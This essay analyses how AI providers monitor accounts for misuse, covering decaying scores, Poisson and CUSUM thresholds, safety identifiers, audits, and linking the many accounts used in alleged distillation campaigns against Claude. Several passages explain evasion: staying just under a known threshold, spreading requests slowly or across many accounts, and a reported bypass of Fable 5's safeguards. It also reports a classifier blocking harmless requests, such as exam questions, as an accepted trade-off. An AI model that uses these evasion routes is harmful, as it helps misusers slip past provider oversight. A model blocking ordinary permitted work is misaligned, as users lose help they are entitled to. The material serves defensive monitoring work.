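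*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) does publish a formula, for detecting attacks that unfold over several messages in one conversation. Each message gets a score from 0 to 1 according to the suspicious phrases it contains. Leaving out two bonus terms, the conversation's score is

peak + ρ × (share of messages with a match) + δ × (number of distinct categories − 1),

with a ceiling of 1. The peak is the highest score of any single message, and ρ and δ are weights. Say that ρ is 0.4 and δ is 0.1 (invented values), and that three messages out of ten match, in two categories, with a peak of 0.5. The score is 0.5 + 0.12 + 0.1 = 0.72. After another 90 harmless messages it falls only to about 0.61, because the peak stays where it is. That may suit a single conversation, but on an account that someone keeps for years, one bad day would count forever.

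A score for accounts should probably fade. A simple version is

S(today) = 0.9 × S(yesterday) + today's severity points.

Suppose that a prohibited request adds 10 points to a user's score, a high-risk one 3, a low-risk one 0.1 and a benign one nothing, and that the score decays by 10% a day. (These numbers are invented.) Someone who makes one high-risk request a day has a score of 3 on the first day, 5.7 on the second and 8.1 on the third. The score levels off at 30, where the daily loss equals the 3 points gained. In general, the score of someone who gains p points a day levels off at p/(1 − r), where the decay factor r is the fraction of the score kept from one day to the next (0.9 in this example).

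Three prohibited requests in one day produce the same 30 points. If the user then stops, the score falls to 27 the next day and halves in about 6.6 days, since ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6. If the provider opened an inquiry at 25 points, it would investigate this user on the first day and the daily user on the eighteenth. The score of someone who added a steady 2 points a day would level off at 20 and never trigger an inquiry.

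Providers need to set the severity points as carefully as the threshold. With these weights, 300 low-risk scans in a day also add up to 30 points, so the provider in effect treats 100 scans as being as bad as one request for ransomware, which a network administrator might dispute.

Factories have long used almost the same formula, the exponentially weighted moving average, to detect drift in a production process. Roberts introduced it in 1959 and showed by simulation that it is useful for detecting small shifts in a process's average, according to Lucas and Saccucci's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*. Low but persistent misuse is a shift of this kind. But people are less regular than machines, and a new job can change someone's use of a model overnight.

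Any score that adds up over time will also rise for heavy legitimate users. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on attempts to copy a model by asking it many questions, notes that tests on single queries may understate the risk of false alarms. It therefore tests its suspicion score on 500 simulated sessions of 50 harmless medical queries each, and on profiles of heavy users. None of the heavy-user profiles set off a false alarm, but the most demanding one, rapid questions for exam revision, came close, with a 95th percentile of 0.57 against a threshold of 0.6. One component of the score grows with the number of queries, from 0.07 after 50 to a maximum of 0.35 after 250. If the components add up, a longer revision session could go well over the threshold.

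### Short and long windows

A provider can also count within a fixed window and ignore everything older. Microsoft's *Abuse Monitoring* describes how the company's healthcare agent service blocks an end user after several problematic prompts in a short period. Such a rule reacts quickly to someone who repeatedly tries to get past the filters. It would do little about the novices in the wet-lab trial, who averaged 23 requests a day but made nearly 900 each over the whole trial.

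A limit of 500 flagged requests in 90 days could catch users who spread their requests over weeks, if the classifier flagged most of those requests. But an automated attack could send 300 requests in two minutes and stay well below the limit. Long windows also count old activity, so a student who finished a security course two months ago may still look suspicious.

Decay factors involve the same trade-off, and a provider can run two scores at once, one fast and one slow. With a factor of 0.5, the fast score halves every day, and one high-risk request a day levels off at 6 points. With a factor of 0.98, the slow score halves in about 34 days and levels off at 150 points for the same activity. A burst of 30 points is five times the usual level on the fast score but a fifth of the usual level on the slow one. Low-volume activity sustained over months shows up mainly on the slow score. The provider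 needs to update both scores with every request, because an attack that sends several requests a second could be over before a nightly calculation.

Some providers adjust their safety checks according to a user's past activity. OpenAI runs additional checks on some requests involving cybersecurity or biology, depending on the request and the account's recent activity. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and remove those filters after a period with few or no violations. A more sensitive filter produces more flags from the same behaviour, so a user could find it hard to get off the stricter setting unless the provider keeps counting at the original sensitivity.

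OpenAI uses a time period differently in the rules it introduced for GPT-5 to address dangerous biology. It sorts requests by risk, and a customer whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the customer loses access to the model. The rule measures persistence after a warning, and the waiting period gives a business time to find the person responsible. The errors have to prevent misuse during that period, because someone who needs only a few answers could get them within the week.

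### When one account serves many people

Everything above assumes that each account has one user. But a company that builds an app on a provider's API may send thousands of people's requests through one account. A tutoring app, for example, might have 50,000 students who each send 20 requests a week. If the classifier wrongly flags one request in 1,000, the app will get about 1,000 flags a week without any misuse, enough to reach the invented threshold used earlier. If one student is trying to build something dangerous and adds 40 flags, the provider would struggle to pick them out from the rest.

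OpenAI's remedy is the safety identifier, a string that the app attaches to each request to show which user sent it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to create it by hashing the user's username or email address, using a function that always turns the same input into the same unreadable string. OpenAI can then count one person's requests without receiving their username or email address. In the tutoring app, the average student would have one flag a year, and the student with 40 in a week would be obvious.

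Identifiers also affect who loses access because of one person's misuse. If suspicious cyber activity exceeds OpenAI's thresholds and the app has not supplied identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the app's whole organisation. If the app has supplied them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. This gives honest businesses a good reason to use identifiers, which OpenAI recommends but does not require.

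The method depends on the app, however. For people who are not logged in, OpenAI accepts a session identifier instead, so a person who starts a new session may look like a new user. Identifiers also do not carry over between OpenAI's different APIs, so an app that offers both text and voice has to send the same one through each, or the person's use is counted as two users'. Some apps reach AI models through another company, such as Vercel, whose gateway has its own field for a safety identifier. The count can then be correct only if every company in the chain fills in the identifier properly. A dishonest business could also make up identifiers, so it makes sense to keep a count for the whole organisation too. OpenAI warns that an entire organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

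Businesses can do some of the counting themselves. Azure customers who send a random identifier for each user can get an abuse score between 0 and 1 for that user and see how it changes over time. Microsoft distinguishes this from its own abuse monitoring and advises customers to check the score against other information before they slow down or suspend anyone. As of July 2025, the dashboard's harm categories were hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, so a business that relied on it might well miss a hacker among its users.

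## How a threshold is set and calibrated

A provider sets a volume threshold to separate two groups of accounts whose counts overlap. How well the threshold separates them depends on how far apart their counts are and how large each group is.

### An invented example

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to misusers. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Each misuser averages 10 flagged requests a month. Everyone else averages 0.2, or one every five months, nearly always because the classifier made a mistake.

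The averages alone do not show how many people will cross a line, because some will have unusual months. The usual model for this is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly x events is

e^(−λ) λ^x / x!

where e is about 2.718 and x! means x × (x − 1) × … × 1. With an average of 0.2, about 82% of accounts have no flagged requests in a given month, 16% have one and 1.6% have two. Only about one in 440,000 has five or more. With an average of 10, 97% have five or more.

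If the provider flags every account that reaches five in a month, it catches about 97 of the 100 misusers and also flags about 23 innocent users. About four out of five flagged accounts belong to misusers, which is an excellent result when misuse is so rare.

Now suppose that 1% of the accounts belong to professionals, such as penetration testers, who average 5 flagged requests a month. More than half of these accounts reach the threshold each month, which raises the number of false positives to about 56,000. Fewer than 1 in 500 flagged accounts now belongs to a misuser, even though the misusers' behavior hasn't changed.

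The provider could set a separate threshold for the professionals. At a threshold of 15, only about 23 honest professionals would cross it each month, but the provider would have only about an 8% chance each month of catching a misuser with an account in this group. The values in between are not much better.

| Threshold for professionals | Honest professionals flagged per month | Misusers in the group caught per month |
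|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56,000 | 97% |
| 8 | 13,300 | 78% |
| 10 | 3,200 | 54% |
| 12 | 550 | 30% |
| 15 | 23 | 8% |

Misusers have 50 times as many flagged requests as ordinary users but only twice as many as professionals, and no choice of threshold can make up for that smaller difference.

Real accounts would vary more than this. If half of the professionals averaged 2 flagged requests and half averaged 8, the group's average would still be 5, but about 860 honest professionals would reach 15 each month instead of 23. A provider that set its threshold from the average and the Poisson formula would expect far fewer honest professionals to reach it than actually would, so it needs to look at how counts are distributed among its customers.

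### Comparing like with like

The separate threshold for professionals is an example of a peer-group baseline, in which the provider compares an account with others of the same kind. Hospital regulators also need such baselines, because a hospital that takes the sickest patients will have more deaths however good its doctors are. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* stresses that a fair comparison also has to allow for the number of patients each hospital treats. Similarly, an AI provider has to allow for the number of people who use each account.

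Statisticians can apply this to individual cases. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, describes a score based on each patient's expected risk of death. The surgeon's score rises when a patient dies, but by less if the patient was already likely to die. Similarly, a provider could estimate how many flagged requests to expect from each account, based on the customer's type, staff size and history, and then measure the excess.

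An account's own history is a useful baseline for detecting a stolen account, because usage may change suddenly after the theft. It is much less useful for detecting someone who has misused their account since opening it, because the baseline already includes the misuse.

Misusers can also use peer groups to avoid detection. If the 100 misusers could all join the professional group by ticking a box, a threshold of 15 would catch about eight of them in a month instead of 97. The provider therefore has to base membership on something it has verified. A real professional who turns to crime is easier to catch than an impostor, because the professional averages 5 legitimate flags a month on top of the 10 harmful ones. Someone who averages 15 flags has a 53% chance of reaching the threshold each month.

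### When no clear line divides the work

The example assumes that a classifier can tell which requests to count. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that anyone can do this well for cybersecurity. In an argument against laws that would require KYC checks on AI customers, it objects that penetration testing, vulnerability research and routine patching could all count as "cyber-related activity". It adds that a hospital's security tester and a member of a ransomware crew could send identical prompts, which would give no way to distinguish them.

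That is true of a single prompt, but a volume threshold can work without a clean division between safe and dangerous requests, as long as misusers have noticeably more flagged requests than their peers. Suppose the classifier is so vague that it flags a lot of ordinary maintenance, raising the average number of flagged requests per ordinary user from 0.2 to 1. The provider in the original example, before the professionals joined, could raise its threshold from 5 to 8. It would then catch 78 misusers instead of 97, with about 100 false positives instead of 23.

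The objection is much stronger against thresholds for professionals. A ransomware crew and a busy testing firm may send the same requests at the same rate. A count can't distinguish them then, so the provider has to find out who authorised the work. Cato expects honest firms to answer truthfully and criminals to lie, so the checks would select for candour. This seems right if the provider takes the user's word, but less so if it can confirm the answer with the owner of the system being tested.

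Cato also worries that a company penalized for missing a risky customer, but not for bothering an innocent one, will rationally flag every borderline case. This is a good argument against a badly designed legal duty, though it doesn't show that a provider setting its own threshold would also flag too much. Anthropic has put its lines in writing as the four categories of cyber use described earlier, and it invites criticism of them. But it also blocks a large fraction of the requests it considers low-risk, so written categories have not removed the borderline cases.

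### Putting a price on mistakes

A cost-weighted threshold makes the trade-off explicit. Let H be the harm that the provider expects to prevent by investigating one misuser, and let C be the cost of investigating one innocent user, including the cost to that user. An inquiry is worth opening when the odds that the account belongs to a misuser are greater than C/H. With M misusers and N innocent users, the odds for an account with x flagged requests are

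(M/N) × (λ₁/λ₀)^x × e^−(λ₁ − λ₀),

where λ₀ is the average for innocent users and λ₁ the average for misusers.

In the example without professionals, the odds that a user is a misuser are about 1 to 290 at four flagged requests, 1 to 6 at five, and almost 9 to 1 at six. If stopping one misuser is worth 100 unnecessary inquiries, the threshold should be five. If it is worth 1,000, the threshold should be four, although this means investigating about 550 more innocent people to catch roughly two more misusers. A provider that is far more worried about one biological weapon than about one more hacker should accept a lower threshold for biology than for hacking.

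The hard part is estimating H, and no formula helps. The most a provider can do is state its choice openly. Anthropic did so for the safety margin on Claude Fable 5, the zone of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company understood the larger margin would frustrate users, but accepted the false positives to make the model's other abilities widely available.

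Independent tests of Fable 5 give some idea of how common false positives can be. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. Exam questions are among the most harmless science questions, so most of that gap presumably consists of false positives.

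The safety margin applies to single requests, and an account-level threshold should probably not copy it. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answers instead, so a user whose request is blocked by mistake gets a somewhat worse answer. Mistakes about whole accounts do more harm, which makes C larger and raises the threshold.

Outside pressure can also change a threshold. Three days after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, the US government placed export controls on the model because it had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of June. Anthropic said weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still added a classifier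 that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. One publicised miss had taken the model offline for more than two weeks, while false positives had never caused a comparable disruption, so a provider in that position has good commercial reasons to set its thresholds too low.

### Percentiles and review capacity

A provider that cannot estimate harms or odds can still rank its accounts. A percentile threshold flags accounts with higher counts than, say, 99.9% of their peers. In the example, this means four or more flagged requests in a month for ordinary users and fourteen or more for professionals. The method uses actual counts, so it doesn't depend on the Poisson formula, and it adjusts by itself when everyone's use grows.

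Automatic adjustment also has drawbacks. Some accounts are always in the top 0.1%, so the provider flags them even in a month without misuse. If misuse spreads through a group, the cutoff rises with it, and the provider flags no more accounts than before.

A percentile also sets the reviewers' workload in advance, so a provider may be tempted to choose one that fits the number of reviewers it has. At the rate of twenty cases a day assumed earlier, one reviewer settles about 400 a month. The 56,000 false positives in the example would need 140 reviewers, so a provider with ten might raise the threshold for professionals to 10 just to match its staffing.

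The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018) reports that U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, capped the number of alerts from its transaction monitoring between 2009 and 2014 based on staffing, when it should have set thresholds based on risk. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned in 2009 that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin". Officials hid the caps from the bank's regulator, and one employee left them out of the minutes of a meeting. The bank's parent company agreed to a penalty of $528 million. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, later penalised a bank official personally. Its director noted that both subordinates and regulators had warned the official about capping alerts.

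No law puts AI providers in general under the same duty, and every provider has limited staff. But the case suggests that providers should decide which accounts are suspicious enough to deserve an inquiry before they separately decide how many inquiries they can complete. If they can't complete them all, managers can see the backlog and address it. Raising the threshold instead would remove the backlog from the records without making those accounts any less suspicious.

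### Adding up evidence over time

Someone in the professional group who makes 13, 12 and 14 flagged requests in successive months stays below a monthly threshold of 15, even though an honest professional would hardly ever have three such months in a row.

Sequential tests can catch such a pattern, because they update a running score as evidence arrives. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two explanations for what an account has done. Here they are that its owner is honest and averages λ₀ flagged requests a month, or is a misuser and averages λ₁. A month with x flagged requests changes the score by

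x ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀).

The score is the logarithm of how many times more likely a misuser is than an honest user to produce the observed count. The provider chooses α, the share of honest accounts it is willing to flag by mistake, and β, the share of misusers it is willing to miss. It flags the account if the score rises to about ln((1 − β)/α) and clears it if the score falls to about ln(β/(1 − α)).

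For the professionals, λ₀ is 5 and λ₁ is 10. A month with 10 flagged requests adds 1.9 to the score, and a month with 5 subtracts 1.5. If α is 0.1% and β is 10%, the two limits are about 6.8 and −2.3. Four typical months are enough to flag a misuser, and two are enough to clear an honest professional.

Clearing an account for good would be a mistake, though, because a thief could take it over the next day. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page of Cambridge University introduced in 1954, has no lower limit. The score simply never falls below zero, so a long good record cannot offset later misuse. For counts, the formula is

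C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + x(t) − k), with k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀).

Here x(t) is the count in month t, and k is an allowance that the provider subtracts each month. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* (2026) explains that this choice of k makes the score a rescaled version of Wald's. For the professionals, k is about 7.2. A professional with 6, 4, 11, 9, 13 and 10 flagged requests in six successive months would have scores of 0, 0, 3.8, 5.6, 11.4 and 14.2. If the provider flags accounts at a score of 12, it flags this one in the sixth month, although no monthly count reached 15.

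Each point on this scale doubles the odds of misuse, because λ₁ is twice λ₀. A score of 12 therefore means that the recent evidence is 2^12, or 4,096, times as likely from a misuser as from an honest professional. On average, an honest account will reach that score by chance less than once every 4,096 months, so 100,000 professionals would produce fewer than 25 false alarms a month. The fixed threshold of 15 produces about as many, but it takes an average of twelve months to catch a misuser, while the CUSUM takes roughly five.

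Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed many of his elderly patients over a period of years. No single death gave him away, because elderly patients often die, and a high number of deaths would not have proved his guilt, because most doctors with many deaths are innocent. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied Wald's method to his records retrospectively and found that it could have raised the alarm well before he was caught. A provider looking for one attacker among thousands of professionals has a similar task, but its data are far less certain than a register of deaths.

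Alarms still need interpretation. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* examines a CUSUM system that sends alerts about deaths in English hospitals. Even with high thresholds, chance alone could have caused about one alert in five. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, which applied the method to birth records, advises investigators to check the data's accuracy before looking for any other cause. For a provider, that would mean first checking whether somebody had changed the classifier.

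The provider also has to choose λ₁, and therefore k, with few past misusers to learn from. *Early detection of influenza outbreaks*, a study of Washington, D.C., tuned k on past flu seasons and found that the best value depended on how many cases a hospital normally had. Few providers will have comparable data on bioweapons attempts. If the professional misusers in the example average 7 flagged requests instead of 10, their average is just below the allowance of 7.2, and the score will take a very long time to detect them. If honest professionals average 7 instead of 5, the score will produce far more false alarms than the provider planned for.

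### Testing a threshold against rare cases

A provider can count the misusers above its threshold because it investigates them, but it doesn't know how many are below. Banks deal with this by also investigating a sample of activity just below the threshold. If the sample contains many cases that should have been reported, the threshold is too high. If cases just above the threshold almost never lead to a report, it may be too low.

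U.S. Bank tested transactions that fell below its alert thresholds, and the U.S. Department of Justice found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of them, and sometimes as much as 80%. Employees repeatedly asked for lower thresholds and more resources, but the bank ended the tests instead. When it later reanalysed six months of activity, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports of suspicious activity, about one for every eleven alerts.

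An AI provider looking for very rare misuse would get a less clear answer. In the original example, with the line at five, about 550 accounts have exactly four flagged requests in a month, and about two of them belong to misusers. If reviewers sampled 100 of these accounts, they would have a 70% chance of finding no misusers. The provider would learn more by asking reviewers a broader question, such as how many of the accounts they would have wanted an explanation from. Banks similarly report activity that looks suspicious and leave it to others to prove a crime.

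Sampling near the threshold also can't find misuse that the classifier misses, because it relies on the same flags as the threshold. To find that misuse, the provider has to audit accounts at random. Greenblatt suggests that human experts could read some randomly chosen requests, or at least a few from every user of a biology service.

Random audits are a poor way to measure how common misuse is. If reviewers examine n random accounts and find no misuse, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean accounts, as many as one account in 1,000 could still belong to a misuser, which would be 10,000 accounts out of 10 million. To show that the rate is no higher than the example's one in 100,000, they would have to review about 300,000 accounts. The audits are worthwhile mainly because a single case can reveal a kind of misuse that nobody had thought to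 count.

Since real misusers are scarce, the provider can also simulate them, as in Greenblatt's red-team trial of 50 varied bioweapons requests. He wants several teams, each with experts in both biology and language models, who know the general design of the safeguards but not necessarily the unpublished details.

Such trials can show that a system is bad more easily than that it is good. If the provider catches 20 out of 20 independent attempts, up to 14% of similar attempts could still succeed, at 95% confidence. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a miss.

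The testers' pace also matters. Fifty flagged requests in an afternoon would exceed a monthly threshold of five, but the same 50 spread evenly over thirteen months would never reach it. A trial of a volume threshold therefore has to include slow attempts, which is expensive. Clymer and colleagues recommend letting red teams work for months and continuing the tests after release, perhaps by paying outsiders for the flaws they find. They would pay testers large sums for success, including for avoiding the monitoring that leads to bans, and would exclude people who own shares in the company. They also warn that tests with too many pessimistic assumptions could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

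### When to reset the level

A threshold is right only for a particular model, classifier and set of customers. Changes to the classifier are probably the most common reason to adjust it. If a new version flags twice as many harmless requests, so that ordinary users average 0.4 flags a month instead of 0.2, a threshold of five produces about 610 false positives instead of 23. The extra classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026 could have raised any count of flagged coding requests in this way.

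A provider can sometimes lower its threshold when its classifier flags fewer harmless requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. In August it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules about harmless uses. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Suppose flagged requests per ordinary user in the example fell by as much, to an average of 0.03 a month, while the misusers' average stayed the same. The provider could then lower its threshold from five to four, catch 99 misusers instead of 97, and expect less than one false positive a month.

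A more capable model may require a lower threshold even if the classifier stays the same, because misusers may need fewer answers. If misusers in the example average 5 flagged requests a month instead of 10, a threshold of five catches only 56% of them. A threshold of four catches 73% but produces about 570 false positives. As models improve, the provider may have to accept more false positives to catch the same share of misusers.

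Some requests become less dangerous once other tools can do the same work, which can justify a higher threshold. On Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability from 2021, gets the lowest rating because every scanner can now detect that vulnerability.

The provider should make these changes on a schedule, and also whenever it releases a model or replaces a classifier. Before switching, it can run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a while to see how many accounts would cross the threshold. OpenAI's guide to its cyber safeguards describes them as "still being calibrated", and this will be true of any such system for as long as the models keep changing.

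### Secret thresholds

None of the large providers appears to publish its numbers. OpenAI refers to "defined thresholds", and Microsoft lists the factors in its abuse score without their weights. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyse a rolling window of a business customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, but does not give the number of signs that would trigger a flag.

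A threshold limits misuse even when people know what it is. If it is set at five flagged requests a month, a misuser can make four a month without attracting attention, so getting 100 answers that the classifier would flag takes 25 months. People who know the threshold can stay under it, as bank customers did with cash deposits. Keeping it secret leaves them unsure how many requests they can make and probably deters some of them, but a threshold that worked only while it was secret would be a weak safeguard.

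When a threshold is secret, a security researcher cannot tell whether next week's work will lead to an inquiry, and an outsider cannot tell whether the provider chose the threshold by weighing risks or based on how many reviewers it had. U.S. Bank hid from its regulator for years that it had based its alert limits on staffing.

Anthropic originally made Fable 5's safeguards against helping to develop advanced language models invisible to users. Fortune (2026) reports sharp criticism from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible, while warning that users might see more false positives as it refined them. Hiding that a safeguard has acted is worse than hiding a threshold's value, because users can't appeal a decision they don't know about.

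Providers could reasonably compromise by publishing the categories of requests that count, the share of accounts flagged, and the share of those later cleared, while showing the thresholds only to an auditor or regulator. Classifiers have already had some outside scrutiny of this sort. Anthropic let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test Fable 5's safeguards, and by the company's own account, the center's researchers found them extraordinarily strong. Account-level thresholds don't seem to have had similar scrutiny.

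The case for keeping the threshold secret would be stronger if misusers could easily get more accounts. Someone with 25 accounts who knows the threshold is five answers a month can collect 100 answers in a month by getting four from each account.

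## Detecting one user behind many accounts

A threshold that applies to each account gives misusers a reason to open more accounts, just as a reporting limit gives bank customers a reason to split their deposits. To counter this, a provider has to work out which accounts belong to the same user and compare their combined use with a threshold. The best-documented cases of one user operating many accounts involve AI companies that allegedly wanted training data for their own models.

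### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and considers this use a breach of its terms. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies generated over 16 million exchanges (requests and their responses) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated over 13 million of them, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

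None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it had but did not publish the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check its attribution. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. But she said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that public information does not show how much distillation helps them.

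The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, fewer than the novices in the wet-lab trial described earlier, who made nearly 900 requests each. Even if an average account had sent all its requests in one week and a classifier had flagged every one, it would not have reached the invented threshold of 1,000 flagged requests in seven days. But some accounts were much busier. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

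In June Anthropic also told US officials that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts, as Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. Alibaba had no comment. In September Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives figures for several of their campaigns.

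| Alleged campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba, June letter | April to June 2026 | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| Alibaba, September report | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | About 43,000 |
| Zhipu | Ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 |
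| Moonshot | Ten days | About 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |

(The averages are simple divisions. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping months but differ so much that they presumably describe different operations, or different ways of attributing accounts.)

A limit on each account's total use might have singled out the Alibaba accounts in the September report, which averaged about 470 exchanges a day, but it could not have singled out Moonshot's, which averaged fewer than six. Anthropic says that Moonshot was secretly forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude, which probably made many of the requests look ordinary too.

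### From pairs of accounts to one total

Anthropic found the February campaigns through signals the accounts shared. DeepSeek's accounts used the same payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Anthropic also compared network addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. It traced the metadata to specific DeepSeek researchers and, in Moonshot's case, matched it to the public profiles of senior staff.

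Similar prompts sent from many accounts can be a sign that one user is behind them. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In the larger Alibaba campaign, more than 3,500 accounts used the same fixed prompt to extract the model's reasoning. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the shared prompt let Anthropic attribute all of the activity to a single effort.

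Accounts changing their behavior at the same time can also be a sign that one user controls them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A simultaneous switch is weaker evidence than a shared payment card, because many ordinary customers also switch when a new model comes out.

A provider can combine such clues by comparing accounts in pairs. For each clue, it estimates how much more common the clue is among pairs run by the same operator than among pairs of strangers. If these ratios are L₁, L₂ and so on, and the clues are independent, then

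odds of a common operator = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × …

where the prior odds are those for two accounts picked at random.

Suppose the prior odds that two accounts have the same operator are 1 to 1,000,000. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Half of pairs with the same operator share a network address, compared with one in 10,000 pairs with different operators. A shared address therefore multiplies the odds by 5,000, which raises them to only 1 to 200. Suppose the two accounts also use the same prompt template, which occurs in 60% of pairs with the same operator and one in 1,000 pairs with different operators. This multiplies the odds by another 600, which raises them to 3 to 1.

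The provider links every pair of accounts whose odds of belonging to the same user pass some cut-off, then groups linked accounts into clusters. If account A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C have nothing in common. The provider then adds up the cluster's flagged requests. The misuser who stayed below the monthly threshold of five by making four flagged requests from each of 25 accounts now has a total of 100.

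The total across linked accounts needs its own threshold, because the links may be wrong. If 25 unrelated users each average 0.2 flagged requests a month, together they average five, and they would reach a threshold of five more than half the time. A threshold of 15 would flag such a group by mistake only about once in 4,400 months. But a real misuser with 25 accounts could stay below that threshold with 14 flagged requests a month and collect 100 answers in eight months. That is much slower than with unlinked accounts, but much faster than the 25 months it would take with a single account.

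Comparing the text and timing of requests across accounts probably works best against operations as large as the ones Anthropic described, which made millions of requests. Someone who needs only 100 answers about biology may leave just a few requests on each account, so the provider would have to rely more on payment and identity information.

### Strangers in the same cluster

False links are hard to avoid because there are so many pairs of accounts to compare. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs, so a test that wrongly links only one in a billion pairs of accounts belonging to different people creates about 50,000 false links. If these are scattered at random, they do little damage because about 99% of accounts have none. But if the test wrongly linked one pair in five million, each account would have two false links on average, and grouping accounts connected by chains of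 links would merge about 80% of all accounts into a single cluster.

False links tend to cluster where people share a network or a habit, as they do at a university. Thousands of students may reach the provider through a few network addresses, and a class may paste the same instructions into the model. The two clues in the example are then no longer independent. If one in 20 pairs of students on the same network shares a template, the template's ratio falls from 600 to 12 and the odds from 3 to 1 to about 1 to 17. A provider that multiplied the original ratios would wrongly link different students' accounts. This could also hide a misuser's flagged requests among everyone else's, as in the tutoring app described earlier.

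The provider can reduce the risk of linking unrelated users by requiring two unrelated kinds of evidence for each link, and by adding an account to a cluster only if it resembles several members. It can also give less weight to IP addresses that it knows belong to universities, large offices or mobile networks. These rules will miss some real links. Toner warned the Senate committee that many ways of restricting distillation and other misuse would probably also flag legitimate activity. Membership of a cluster, like any other flag, is therefore a reason to review an account but not to ban it.

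### What identity checks add

Linking finds duplicate accounts after someone has opened them. A KYC check, as in Greenblatt's proposal, makes them harder to open. It also makes linking easier, because the provider can see when two applications carry the same passport number and either refuse the second account or count its usage with the first account's. A provider that checks each document but never compares applications would lose most of this benefit.

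The effect on a misuser's budget depends on how much they use each account. If an account costs c to open and is used for R exchanges before the provider closes it, it adds c/R to the cost of each exchange. At the February average of 670 exchanges, a $1 account adds about 0.15 cents per exchange. If KYC checks raised the cost of an account to $100 (an invented figure), the account would add about 15 cents per exchange, and 24,000 accounts would cost $2.4 million.

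A company that wants to catch up with the leading models might well pay that. Someone who wants 25 accounts to collect answers about biology would pay only $2,500 but would also have to find 25 identities that pass the check, which takes time and creates witnesses. KYC checks therefore seem more useful against lone misusers than against well-funded organisations, which can recruit people or set up companies to apply on their behalf.

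Identity checks have to cover every way of getting an account. Anthropic says that people setting up fraudulent accounts most commonly exploited its educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes, and that it has strengthened verification for all three. Genuine students and researchers presumably now have to prove more about themselves.

### Resellers and cloud platforms

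The accused companies may have used accounts that others opened. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories buy access from commercial proxy services, which resell Claude and other models through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

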